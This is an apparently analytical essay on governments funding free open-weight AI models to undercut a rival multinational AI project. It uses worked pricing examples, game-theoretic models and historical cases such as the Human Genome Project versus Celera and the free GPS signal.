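# State-sponsored open-weight AI releases as a spoiler strategy against a rival bloc

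## What is a spoiler release, and what would it be aimed at?

A spoiler release is an AI model that a government helps put online for free to weaken a rival. The most important rival here would be a group of states, not yet formed, that would build advanced AI together and rely partly on the income from charging for it.

Suppose ten countries pool their money and train the most capable model in the world. They sell access to it, and the income helps pay for the next model. Four months later, a country outside the group pays one of its own companies to publish a nearly equal model that anyone can download for free. Some customers switch to the free model, and the ten countries lose some of their income and most of their head start. No court order or trade sanction will reverse either loss, because copies of the free model are already on thousands of machines.

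The ten countries are the bloc, their programme is a joint project, and the country that pays for the free model is the sponsor. It is unclear whether a real government would do this on purpose, what it would cost, or how long it could continue. Most of the evidence comes from China, where companies have released a series of strong free models since January 2025 with some state help.

### Weights, prices and lead

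A large language model such as GPT, Claude or Kimi is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. American labs generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Customers can use these closed models but never get a copy. They connect through an app or through an API, a paid link between their own software and the developer's machines. API use is usually priced per million tokens, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. The developer of an open-weight model instead posts the weights publicly, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model or change it.

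"Open-weight" promises less than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. The paper also stresses that publication is irreversible, because anyone can copy the weights and pass them on indefinitely, and that licence terms do little to stop misuse. Neither the rival bloc nor the sponsor can therefore take the model down, even if the sponsor comes to regret the release.

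Running a model with free weights still costs money for chips and electricity. The hosting cost is this expense, excluding the cost of developing the model. Suppose the bloc charges $10 per million tokens and spends $2 on serving them, leaving $8 for research and the next training run. Its pricing power is its ability to keep charging $10 without losing customers. A cloud company that downloads a free model has no training costs to recover, so it could offer a similar service for $3 and still make money.

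The bloc's pricing power depends on being ahead. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date, and the bloc's lead is the time between its reaching a capability and an outsider reaching the same one. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, uses a related measure, the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. It treats this premium and the speed of progress as the two things that should decide what smaller countries do about AI. A spoiler release is an outsider's attempt to shrink the premium.

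### The projects it could hit

No joint project is running today. The idea has gained supporters because most countries depend on American companies for the best models, and in June 2026 they learned how easily they could lose that access. Winter-Levy recounts that the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models and barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly. It later lifted both restrictions. Other countries do have research talent to pool. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

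The published proposals differ in many ways, but for judging a spoiler release the difference that counts is who pays the bills.

Some would rely on state funding. The most detailed plan of this kind is *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It is modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which Chatham House notes is publicly funded by 23 member states. The AI version would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The European Union, the member countries and some private partners would commit most of the money in advance. The institution could also license its unpublished models to trusted companies and rent out spare computing capacity, but the Centre for Future Generations considers this income unpredictable and advises budgeting for it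 conservatively.

A spoiler release would cost such an institution some licence fees, but the institution would keep operating. The damage would be political. AI chips last about four years on average, so the members would soon have to pay for replacements, and a finance minister could reasonably ask why they should spend tens of billions on something anyone can download.

Other projects would depend on sales for income. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out an "Intelsat for AGI", where AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It is a work-in-progress research note, but it is unusually specific and includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan,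 South Korea and Germany. Members would buy equity, share the profits in proportion to it, and stop training frontier models outside the project. Non-members that agreed not to train such models could buy access through an API and would get a small share of the profits. Releasing weights would take a two-thirds vote, so the United States, with 52% of the equity, could not do it alone.

Almost every part of this design assumes that the project has something scarce to sell. If a near-equal model is free, the project's equity is worth less, and so is the promise of API access that was supposed to keep outsiders from training their own models. Forethought also wants the project to hold at least a short monopoly so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and considers even a pause of a few months potentially very valuable. A project with a lead of only a few weeks could not pause that long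 without losing it.

The original Intelsat, a consortium that ran the world's communications satellites from the 1960s, shows that the sales model can work, but also that ordinary competition can erode a consortium's pricing power. Members put in capital, paid for what they used and earned a return, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed tiny. Domestic and regional satellite systems, and later fibre-optic cables, did far more harm. They took business from Intelsat and forced it to cut its prices, and in 2001 it became a private company.

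One kind of joint project would have hardly any pricing power to lose. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) proposes an "Airbus for AI", an international public-private lab that would train a family of base models and give them away as a public utility. The sponsor of a spoiler release could not undercut free models, but it could still embarrass the lab by publishing something better.

The larger schemes are expensive enough to push them towards sales, whatever their founders would prefer. In Tom Reed's write-up of an interview, Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who wants allied democracies to build frontier models together, puts the cost at something like $500 billion over four years. Governments could in principle pay this, but few would turn down income that reduced the bill. That income is uncertain even without a spoiler release. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht observes that companies close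 behind the leaders do not seem to see a business case in being second-best, and gives the example of xAI, which now rents computing power to its competitor Anthropic.

The nearest thing to a real joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission only days ago, on 2 December 2026. It combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research lab, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement. The lab will be non-profit, and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second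 quarter of 2027. Leicht's plan would cost several hundred times as much per year.

EFAI does not look like a business that a free model could ruin. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes what seems to be the same project at the planning stage, when its purpose was pre-commercial research, with spin-out companies to follow. The kind of joint project most exposed to a spoiler release, one that sells access to a leading model, is still only a proposal.

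### A test for spoiler releases

Governments support AI for all sorts of reasons, and companies publish weights for all sorts of reasons. A release counts as a spoiler only if it meets three conditions:

1. A state pays for the release or directs it.
2. Harm to the rival is one of the state's aims.
3. The release would not otherwise have happened in that form.

The test is strict because it is easy to confuse supporting AI in general with supporting the publication of weights, or with intending to hurt somebody. A government that gives a lab cheap electricity is supporting AI. If the lab then publishes its model, that alone is no evidence that the government supported publishing the weights or intended to hurt anybody.

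EUROPA has state backing but no visible aim of doing harm. In June 2026 the European Commission chose this consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, as the winner of a contest to build an openly available model. Entrants had to propose a model with more than 400 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and EUROPA's will cover all 24 official EU languages. A company seems unlikely to choose that specification unprompted, so the release probably depends on the state as well. But the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) gives the aims as wider access, language coverage and strategic autonomy. American labs may lose some European customers if the model is good, but the test is about aims, and that loss would be a side effect.

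Nvidia, the American chip maker, is closer to the reverse case. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* counts Nvidia's growing family of open models, Nemotron, among American companies' efforts to fight back against Chinese ones, so the releases may well be aimed at a rival. But no state sponsor appears in the story, and Nvidia has an ordinary commercial motive. Chips are a complement to models, which means they sell better when models get cheaper.

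Some releases would have happened anyway. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and had to stop taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own machines. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that this "unlocks" computing power that others have paid for, while Moonshot can keep selling its own subscriptions and API access. Even if Beijing had subsidised Moonshot and wanted to hurt American labs, K3 might still not count as a spoiler release, because the company had good reason to publish without being asked.

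The words "in that form" cover releases that would have happened anyway, but later or with a weaker model. A sponsor could pay a company to publish its best model instead of last year's, or to publish in March instead of September. For a rival bloc that depends on its lead, losing those six months could be most of the damage.

Intention is the hardest condition to establish, because a government would have reason to talk about sharing and access whether or not it meant harm. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", which is consistent with either intention.

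### The Chinese releases

The releases that supply most of the evidence run over less than two years:

- January 2025: DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, publishes R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Its capability and low cost shock investors around the world.
- During 2025: other Chinese companies publish too. Alibaba's Qwen models come into wide use among developers, and Baidu, which had kept its models closed, begins to release the weights of some of its best ones, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) records.
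- July 2026: Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and says that the full weights will follow by 27 July. On Moonshot's own benchmarks it generally beats OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and trails Claude Fable 5.
- November 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

This record has weaknesses as a stand-in for the ten-country scenario. The companies facing the Chinese releases are private American labs, which answer to investors and need revenue to justify their spending. A joint project backed by tax money could lose the same customers and carry on. The Chinese evidence therefore applies best to a project that depends on sales, especially one like Forethought's, which would hire a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to do the work. It applies much less to a project modeled on CERN.

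China does not closely match the scenario's sponsor either. The scenario involves one government deciding to release one model, whereas in China many companies with different commercial strategies make these decisions. Stanford HAI judges that state support has contributed substantially to the success of open-weight models there but is not the only cause. American export controls have also kept these companies short of advanced chips since 2022, and Chan thinks this shortage partly explains why open weights appeal to them. A country with plenty of chips might have to pay its companies a good deal more to give away their best models.

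## How would a free model cut a rival's prices and lead?

Once a free model is available, the rival can charge no more than the hosting cost plus what its better quality is worth to the customer. A worked example shows how low that limit can be.

### The price ceiling

One developer, the leader (the bloc in the ten-country scenario), sells a closed model of quality 100. Serving any model costs $4 per customer per month. Each buyer has a θ (theta), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much they value quality, and will pay at most θ times a model's quality in dollars per month. A law firm with θ = 0.9 would pay up to $90 a month for the leader's model, and a student with θ = 0.1 would pay up to $10. Every value of θ is equally common.

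Start with the leader alone in the market. At a price p, everyone with θ above p/100 buys, which is a share 1 − p/100 of the potential buyers. Profit per potential buyer is then

(p − 4) × (1 − p/100).

A higher price earns the leader more from each customer but drives some customers away. Profit is highest at $52, halfway between the $4 hosting cost and the $100 that is the most any buyer would pay. At that price, 48% of potential buyers sign up and the leader earns $48 from each after hosting, an average of $23.04 per potential buyer.

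Now the sponsor publishes a model of quality 80. Any cloud company can host it, so competition pushes its price down to the $4 hosting cost. A buyer gets a net value of 80θ − 4 from the free model and 100θ − p from the leader's, so the leader wins a buyer only if 20θ exceeds p − 4. In effect, the leader can now charge only for the 20 points of quality that the free model lacks. If m is its markup over the hosting cost, its profit is m × (1 − m/20), which peaks at m = 10. The leader's best price falls from $52 to $14 and its profit from $23.04 to $5.

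A worse free model reduces the leader's profit less. If the free model's quality is 50, the leader's best price is $29, which earns it a profit of $12.50. If the free model's quality is 20, the leader can still charge $44 and earn $20.

If the leader's quality exceeds the free model's by a gap g, the leader's best markup is g/2, half of all potential buyers choose the leader, and its profit is g/4. A leader of quality 1,000 competing with a free model of quality 980 would also earn $5. This rule fails only when the free model is so poor (below a quality of about 8 here) that the leader's customers would not consider paying even $4 to run it.

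The leader in this example loses no customers. Its share of potential buyers rises from 48% before the release to 50% afterwards because it cuts its price. Another 45% now use the free model, all of whom previously bought nothing. The release hurts the leader only by lowering its price, so the number of downloads or users would be a poor measure of the harm.

Publishing weights is also a cheap way to undercut a rival, because users take on some of the hosting cost. In the cost functions of *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the more open a model is, the more of that cost moves from the developer to the user. A sponsor could pay for the hosting too, making the model free to use. In the example, the leader would then charge $12 and earn $3.20. But releasing the weights would already have caused most of the fall in the leader's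 earnings, and the sponsor would be spending $2.40 per potential buyer every month to reduce those earnings by another $1.80.

### Why the effect fades

Nobody can recall a published model, but it holds down the leader's price less as the leader's own model improves. Suppose the leader raises its model's quality from 100 to 130 while the free one stays at 80. The gap is now 50, so the leader's price returns to $29 and its profit to $12.50. To push the profit back down to $5, the sponsor has to release a new model of quality 110, and then another when the leader improves again.

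| Leader's quality | Best free model | Leader's price | Leader's profit per potential buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | $52 | $23.04 |
| 100 | 50 | $29 | $12.50 |
| 100 | 80 | $14 | $5.00 |
| 130 | 80 | $29 | $12.50 |
| 130 | 110 | $14 | $5.00 |
| 130 | none | $67 | $30.53 |

With no free rival, the improved model would have earned $30.53 (last row), so the old release still costs the leader about $18, almost exactly as much as it did at the start. The loss shrinks only as a share of the leader's potential profit, from 78% when the free model was new to 59% after the upgrade. If the leader reached a quality of 400, the share would be 18%.

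Even that lasting $18 depends on nobody else offering a quality-80 model at close to cost, and somebody probably would have done so soon. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cheapest models at each level of performance on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The price fell 31-fold per year at the highest level but only 1.7-fold at the lowest. If prices near the frontier drop that fast anyway, a sponsor's release mostly brings forward a price cut, perhaps by months. A sponsor that wants a lasting effect would need to keep releasing models close enough to the frontier to matter.

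### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that customers can switch models at no cost. If rewriting software and retraining staff would cost each buyer the equivalent of $6 a month, the leader's best price against the quality-80 model rises from $14 to $17. The leader then keeps 65% of potential buyers, and its profit is $8.45 instead of $5.

Part of the cost of switching models comes from experience. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a company that builds a product on someone else's AI model. As the company runs the product, it learns where the AI model fails and how best to adapt it, which makes staying cheaper than leaving. Published tools and settings encourage companies to build on a model, but some of those materials also make it easier to move to a competitor's, so a sponsor cannot count on keeping the users it wins.

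A leader can also charge more than the quality gap would suggest if customers simply like its model. The example assumes everyone agrees which model is better, which *Demand for LLMs* (2025) calls vertical differentiation. The paper contrasts this with horizontal differentiation, where some people prefer one model and others prefer another at the same price. If differentiation were only vertical, the best model at each price would take all the demand, but the study does not find this in its data.

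Customers also rarely buy a model without software, support and links to their own data. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that open weights put competitive pressure mainly on the model part of this bundle. That protects a company that earns its money from the other parts, but a developer that earns most of its money from selling model access could see its margins shrink before it had built anything else to sell.

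Trust also matters, though its value is harder to estimate. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy point out in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) that AI agents need passwords and permission to act for their users, and that customers abroad may hesitate to give these to a Chinese lab. Running the weights on their own machines removes part of the worry because the data stays there, but it doesn't reveal what behaviors the developer trained into the model.

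All of these weaken the price ceiling, which appears weaker in the real market than in the example. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on the model marketplace OpenRouter, finds that large price differences shift demand only weakly. Closed models keep the valuable work, and open ones take the cheap, high-volume work. The example predicts this split, because the buyers who care most about quality stay with closed models, but those buyers still pay more than it would lead us to expect.

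However, the example omits competition among the American labs, so it overstates how much a free model would take from each of them. Its leader starts as a monopolist at $52, whereas the labs already charge less than a monopolist would. A joint project with no closed rivals would have more to lose than each lab does now.

### Why would anyone pay for this?

The example shows what the leader loses, but the sponsor has not yet gained anything, because its customers pay $4 for something that costs $4 to provide. Economists and software people have several explanations for spending money this way, and these explanations imply quite different intentions.

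The best-known explanation in the technology business concerns complements, which are products used together. In Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that companies fund the development of free software out of self-interest: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Commoditising a product means making it so interchangeable that sellers can charge little more than cost. Netscape gave away its web browser in the hope of selling server software. IBM published the interfaces of its personal computer so that other manufacturers would produce many cheap add-in cards, which made the computer more attractive.

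The same thing happens in the worked example. When the leader is alone, 48% of potential buyers use AI, and serving them costs $1.92 per potential buyer. After the quality-80 release, 95% use it, and serving them costs $3.80. The companies that sell the chips, electricity or cloud capacity almost double their sales, and it matters little to them whose model buyers use. A state whose companies are strong in those businesses could fund free models just to raise those sales, without considering the leader, and such a release would fail the test for a spoiler.

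*Laws of Tech*, an essay that develops Spolsky's idea, adds a more defensive motive. A company that dominates one layer of an industry encourages fierce competition in the next layer so that no monopolist can emerge there and squeeze it. A state might likewise publish models so that no foreign bloc could charge it monopoly prices or cut it off. This is much closer to a spoiler strategy, because the state does aim to weaken the rival's pricing power, though it does so to protect itself.

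The strategy can also hurt the sponsor. Spolsky's example is Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that promoted free software, which should have helped it sell hardware. But Sun also promoted Java, which made hardware interchangeable too by letting programs run on any machine. That left Sun with little it could charge extra for. A sponsor whose labs want to sell access to their own models runs the same risk, because every free release also lowers the maximum price those labs can charge.

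#### Predation

In the predation explanation, the sole aim is to harm a competitor. The predator accepts losses now to drive that competitor out or keep it small.

Economists long doubted that predation made sense, because a sound company under attack could borrow enough to survive, and a predator who knew this would not bother to attack. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) answers this objection. Investors cannot watch everything a manager does, so they threaten to stop funding the company if results are poor. The threat keeps the manager honest, but it also means a competitor can cut off the company's funding by making its results poor. Investors can make an attack less effective by being more patient, but then the manager has less reason to work hard. The best contract therefore gives up some protection against attack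 and some of the manager's incentive to work.

The worked example shows why finance is the weak point. Moving from quality 100 to 130 raises the leader's profit by about $7.50 whether or not the free model exists, so the release barely changes the reward for improving. Commenters on a LessWrong post, *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, reached a similar view, arguing that the incentive to push ahead survives if revenue is proportional to the gap over the best open model. But the release does reduce the cash available to fund improvements. If the upgrade costs $6 per potential buyer, a leader earning $23.04 can pay for it out of income almost four times over. A leader earning $5 has to raise the last dollar from outside, and an investor who sees a 78% fall in profit may doubt that the free model is the leader's only problem.

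An ordinary predator also needs to make its money back, usually by raising prices once the competitor has gone. Free weights make that very difficult. If the leader gave up and the sponsor started selling a closed model of quality 100, customers could still download the free model of quality 80, so the sponsor, like the leader before it, could charge no more than $14. Predation by open weights is therefore a poor business plan, but it makes more sense for a government that wants the rival weaker for reasons of security or power and does not expect the money back.

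#### Trade subsidies

Governments also subsidise companies to win export markets, and economists have a respectable theory of when this pays. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984) covers industries with few firms and high profits. A subsidy lets the home company commit to selling more, so the foreign company sells less and some of its profit shifts to the home company.

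A small example shows how the subsidy can more than pay for itself. Two companies from different countries sell in a third country, and each has costs of $4 per unit. The market price is $16 minus the total number of units sold. Without subsidies, each company sells 4 units and makes a profit of $16. If one government adds a subsidy of $3 per unit, its company sells 6 units and the foreign one cuts back to 3. The subsidy costs $18, but the home company's profit rises by $20. The foreign company's profit falls to $9.

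The other government can do the same. If both choose their best subsidy, each country ends up with $11.52 after paying for it, less than the $16 it had when nobody intervened. *Strategic Trade Policy*, a later survey by Spencer and Brander (2008), describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. The original result can also fail if the companies compete on price instead of quantity.

This theory explains well why a government would give its AI labs cheap chips or electricity, but it doesn't explain well why the labs should then give their models away. The subsidy pays because there are profits to capture, and a free release destroys those profits for everybody.

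Subsidies for using AI do not reliably lead to open weights either. Xu and colleagues model a government that helps companies pay for access to an AI model. Sometimes everyone gains, but in other cases the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy and makes the model less open, so the companies pay more than before. A state that wants open weights has to pay for openness specifically.

### When labs publish without being paid

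Before crediting a sponsor with a release, it is worth asking whether the lab would have published anyway. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, built a formal model of this choice. The players can be companies or countries. Each has a position in a race, measured in scientific progress, and each decides whether to open its model. Opening brings the player a gain δ (delta) from outsiders' improvements, a better reputation and easier recruitment. It also gives each rival j a gain Δj, because rivals can study the model and build on it. The race is winner-takes-all, so a player cares only about its own position minus that of its strongest rival:

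payoff = own position − best rival's position.

A player opens its model if δ is greater than the amount by which opening would raise the best rival's position. Suppose the leader is at 100, the follower is at 80, and δ is 5. If the follower opens its model, it rises to 85, while the leader, which has little to learn from it, rises only to 102. The follower therefore opens, because doing so narrows the gap from 20 to 17. If the leader opens its model, it rises to 105 but the follower rises to 88, so the leader stays closed to avoid shrinking its lead.

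Developers' behavior fits this pattern. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared major releases and found that developers were about 10 percentage points less likely to open a model when its lead over the best open one was 10 points larger on a 100-point scale. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, gave a similar account in March 2024, before his company had published the weights of its Kimi models. Kotasthane and colleagues quote him saying that opening a leading model would very likely be irrational, and that "It's the laggards who might do that instead". This behavior doesn't require a government or any wish to hurt the leader, and in the formal model publishing can only help a rival.

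Adding a third lab to the example can give a state a reason to get involved. Suppose the third lab stands at 97, and the follower's release would lift it by 9, to 106, while the leader rises to 102. The follower would then be 21 behind its best rival, worse than before, so it would keep its model closed. But if the third lab is in the follower's country, the release would move that country's best lab from 3 points behind the foreign leader to 4 points ahead, and the government would be willing to pay the follower to publish. This example extends the published model and uses invented numbers, but the logic holds whenever a government cares about its labs as a team and each lab cares about itself. Such a release would depend on state money, but its aim would not be to do harm.

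The formal model has no prices, so a release cannot reduce the leader's income, which limits what the model can show about spoilers. It also treats the gains from openness as fixed and known to all, though the paper suggests uncertainty about them as a subject for later work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists some commercial gains that belong in the calculation: wider adoption, a technical standard built around one's own model, sales of complements, and damage to a competitor's product. Commey worries that these gains can make a release profitable for the developer while other people bear the harm from any misuse.

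### How the lead shrinks

A release can cut the rival's price within days. Its effect on the lead is slower and much less certain.

Releasing a model lets others catch up with the bloc but leaves the sponsor as far behind as it was before. If the sponsor is four months behind, a country that was three years behind can download the model and be only four months behind in what it can use, though not in its ability to train the next model. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can bring the sponsor closer to the frontier whether or not it publishes the result.

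#### Starving the leader

Free models can also erode a rival's lead indirectly. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that they leave American labs with less revenue to fund the next generation of research, which over time narrows the capability gap that justifies the labs' prices.

The worked example suggests that the leader's quality gap over the free models could grow or shrink, depending on its initial size. Suppose the leader has no income except its profit, each dollar of profit buys two points of quality per round, and the sponsor's free models improve by 10 points per round. With a gap of 20 points, the leader earns $5 and improves by 10 points, so the gap stays the same. With a gap of 24, it earns $6 and improves by 12, so the gap grows. With a gap of 16, it earns $4 and improves by only 8. The gap falls to 14, then 11, and keeps closing faster because the leader's shrinking profit pays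 for less research each round.

The numbers are made up, but the general pattern matters. A sponsor already close to the leader can start a spiral, while one too far behind may spend heavily and still fall further behind. The spiral stops as soon as the leader can raise money elsewhere, from investors who believe in it or from member states.

#### Help from outsiders

Publishing a model also draws in researchers and developers who do not work for the sponsor. Habibi found that research activity among people working on language models rose significantly after Meta released LLaMA, an early open-weight model. By August 2026 developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on the sharing site Hugging Face, according to a count that Xu and colleagues cite.

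Most of this effort probably does little to advance the frontier. Habibi notes that adapting an existing model to a new task costs a small fraction of training one from scratch, so many outsiders can produce a version for legal work or Portuguese, but very few can produce a better base model. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, Yang said in August 2025, after Moonshot had opened its Kimi K2 model, that publishing the weights did not help improve the base model, though it could help find customers. Having 150,000 variations on its last model may therefore help a company catch up with a bloc less than it appears to.

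#### The study group

Learning between labs looks more promising. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compares the Chinese labs to a study group whose members build on each other's public releases. The technology writer Kevin Xu calls this the "shared artifacts" effect. Labs that can inspect each other's models avoid paying separately for the same experiments, while closed labs duplicate one another's spending. Kotasthane and colleagues, who report both views, treat this as a self-reinforcing loop in which releases make research cheaper and cheaper research leads to more releases.

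Publishing a model could shorten the rival's lead if the sponsor has several capable labs, because publication speeds up several of them at once. A sponsor with only one capable lab would have no one to share its work with except the rival.

#### What the bloc gets out of it

The rival bloc can also download the sponsor's weights on the day they are released, test them, and copy any technique that works, while keeping its own weights private.

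One-way sharing of this kind has a different effect from sharing by everyone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, analyses the extreme case in which all labs immediately publish all their findings about improving AI. No lab can then get ahead, and each bears the full risk of catastrophe that its research adds, so the labs slow down to the pace they would have agreed on together. In Gan's illustrative calibration, this lengthens the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field from 18 months to 69. Gan warns that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the calculation leaves out. A spoiler release has all these problems. The sponsor publishes finished models after a delay and the rival bloc publishes nothing,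 so the bloc still has a lead to protect and a reason to keep racing.

How much the leader can learn from a release depends on how close the sponsor's model is to its own. Mladenovic and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a leader far ahead learns little from a weak competitor's release. But a weak model barely lowers the leader's price. A sponsor at quality 95 would force that price down to $6.50, a markup of only $2.50, but would also publish work that the leader's researchers would very much like to see.

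## Have governments given technology away to weaken a rival before?

Governments have often given technology away, and this has sometimes hurt companies selling something similar, but it is hard to find a government that set out to cause that harm. Four cases are similar enough to a spoiler release to compare: the public map of the human genome, the free GPS signal, American money for open mobile-network standards, and China's subsidised solar panels. The intention to weaken a rival is clearest in the mobile-network case, though that effort seems to have harmed its target the least so far.

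### The human genome

The Human Genome Project read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA between 1990 and 2003. American government agencies and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for most of the sequencing. In May 1998 a new company, Celera Genomics, said it would do the same within three years. It planned to sell access to its database, while public laboratories put much of the same information online for free.

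The project's laboratories agreed to publish new DNA sequences daily at a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, two years before Celera existed, so the free releases did not begin as a response to the company. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the habit to biologists studying a nematode worm, who shared unfinished data to catch errors and coordinate their work. But the rules, later called the Bermuda Principles, were also aimed at companies that were applying for patents on thousands of gene fragments whose function nobody knew. Most people at the meeting wanted to stop such patents, including any from their own laboratories, and publishing a sequence makes it much harder to patent later as a new discovery.

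The public project moved its completion date forward from 2005 to 2003 and decided to publish a rough draft first. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) reports that many observers attributed these changes to Celera's arrival. The draft therefore comes closer to a spoiler than the Bermuda rules do. But the project also had a good reason to publish that was unrelated to hurting Celera. About 1,700 genes were for a time available only from the company, and Williams estimates that its restrictions reduced later research and product development on them by 20 to 30%.

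The race seems to have cost the American government little extra. The National Human Genome Research Institute (2003) put the project's cost at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, of which only a small fraction went on human sequencing and the rest on other organisms, new technology and related research. The yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* show American spending growing by about $30 million a year in the two years before Celera appeared and about $27 million a year in the five years after. These figures leave out the Wellcome Trust, so the full cost of racing may have been higher.

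#### The Clinton–Blair statement

On 14 March 2000 Bill Clinton and Tony Blair jointly called for raw data on the human genome to be freely available to scientists everywhere. Lewis's *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data* reports that shares in two companies that sold genetic data fell that day, Celera's by 19% and Incyte's by 27%.

The statement looked hostile because talks between Celera and the public project had just collapsed. The Sanger Institute's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000) quotes a Wellcome Trust governor as saying that Celera's demands seemed to amount to "an effective monopoly over the human genome". But in the White House's *Press Briefing by Dr. Neal Lane* (2000), Lane, Clinton's science adviser, said that the statement had nothing to do with those talks and that the two governments had discussed its principles for months. He also said he understood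 that Celera's head, Craig Venter, agreed with it. Investors may have misunderstood the statement. BioCentury's *$10.4B knocked off genomics stocks* (2000) attributes the sell-off to false reports that the US patent office had decided against patents on genes.

The statement also explains little of Celera's longer decline. CNNfn's *Genome stocks end mixed* (2000) reports that the shares had risen from about $7 to a peak of $276 in the year to early March 2000. Bioprocess Online (2000) reports a fall of 35 points on 14 March, which implies that they had already lost about a third of their peak value before the two leaders spoke. By September 2002 they were worth about $9, based on the market value in the annual report of Celera's parent company, Applera (*Form 10-K*, 2002). Biotechnology shares had crashed in the meantime, so it is difficult to say how much of the fall was due to free data.

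#### What happened to Celera's sales

Celera's customers kept paying. Revenue more than doubled to $89.4 million in the year to June 2001, according to The Pharma Letter's *Celera losses deepen in fiscal 2001* (2001), and was still growing that autumn. Williams reports that drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year, although it was public knowledge that the free project would cover all of Celera's genes by 2003. Venter explained that they "didn't want to wait for it".

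But these sales fell far short of Celera's costs. The company lost $186.2 million in the same year, and its research spending alone was almost twice its revenue. It bought a drug-discovery company in November 2001, Venter left in January 2002, and in April a sister company took over marketing the database. The subscription service survived until 2005, when Celera closed it and gave the data to a public archive. Agres reports in *Dueling Databases* that the service had earned hundreds of millions of dollars by then.

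The free genome probably limited what Celera could earn, because most of what the company sold would eventually be available for free. But customers didn't leave at once, because even a temporary lead was worth millions of dollars a year to a drug company.

#### A more deliberate spoiler

Another episode in genetics is closer to a spoiler strategy, although companies led it. In 1993 the drug company SmithKline Beecham agreed a $125 million deal for exclusive access to gene fragments collected by the biotechnology firm Human Genome Sciences. In 1994 its competitor Merck responded by putting an initial $10 million into university research that would identify such fragments and publish them, so that nobody could own them. Sturdy (2025) argues in *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* that Merck and other large drug companies did this to stop biotechnology firms from gaining power over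 them, not out of public spirit.

Public bodies joined the next attempt. In 1997, in a discussion led by a Merck executive, an advisory council to the US genome programme decided to build a free collection of SNPs, the single-letter differences between one person's DNA and another's, before private companies could restrict access to them. The resulting consortium combined public and charitable funders with 13 companies. By 2005, even its most confident commercial competitors had conceded that they might as well publish their own SNPs.

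Merck could do this cheaply because its profits came from drugs, and it needed these fragments to develop them. This is another example of giving away a complement. Merck also had to publish each fragment only once.

### GPS and Galileo

The US military built the satellite navigation system GPS for its own use but let civilians receive a signal for free. It deliberately made that signal less accurate, so an ordinary receiver could be off by about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice on 1 May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved roughly tenfold.

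The European Union was then planning a rival system, Galileo. It hoped that private investors would pay about two-thirds of the cost of deploying the full system and earn the money back partly by charging for better signals. A more accurate free signal made that plan harder to finance. It cost the United States almost nothing, because taxpayers had already paid for the satellites. The policy has lasted 26 years, and in 2007 the US government decided that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal.

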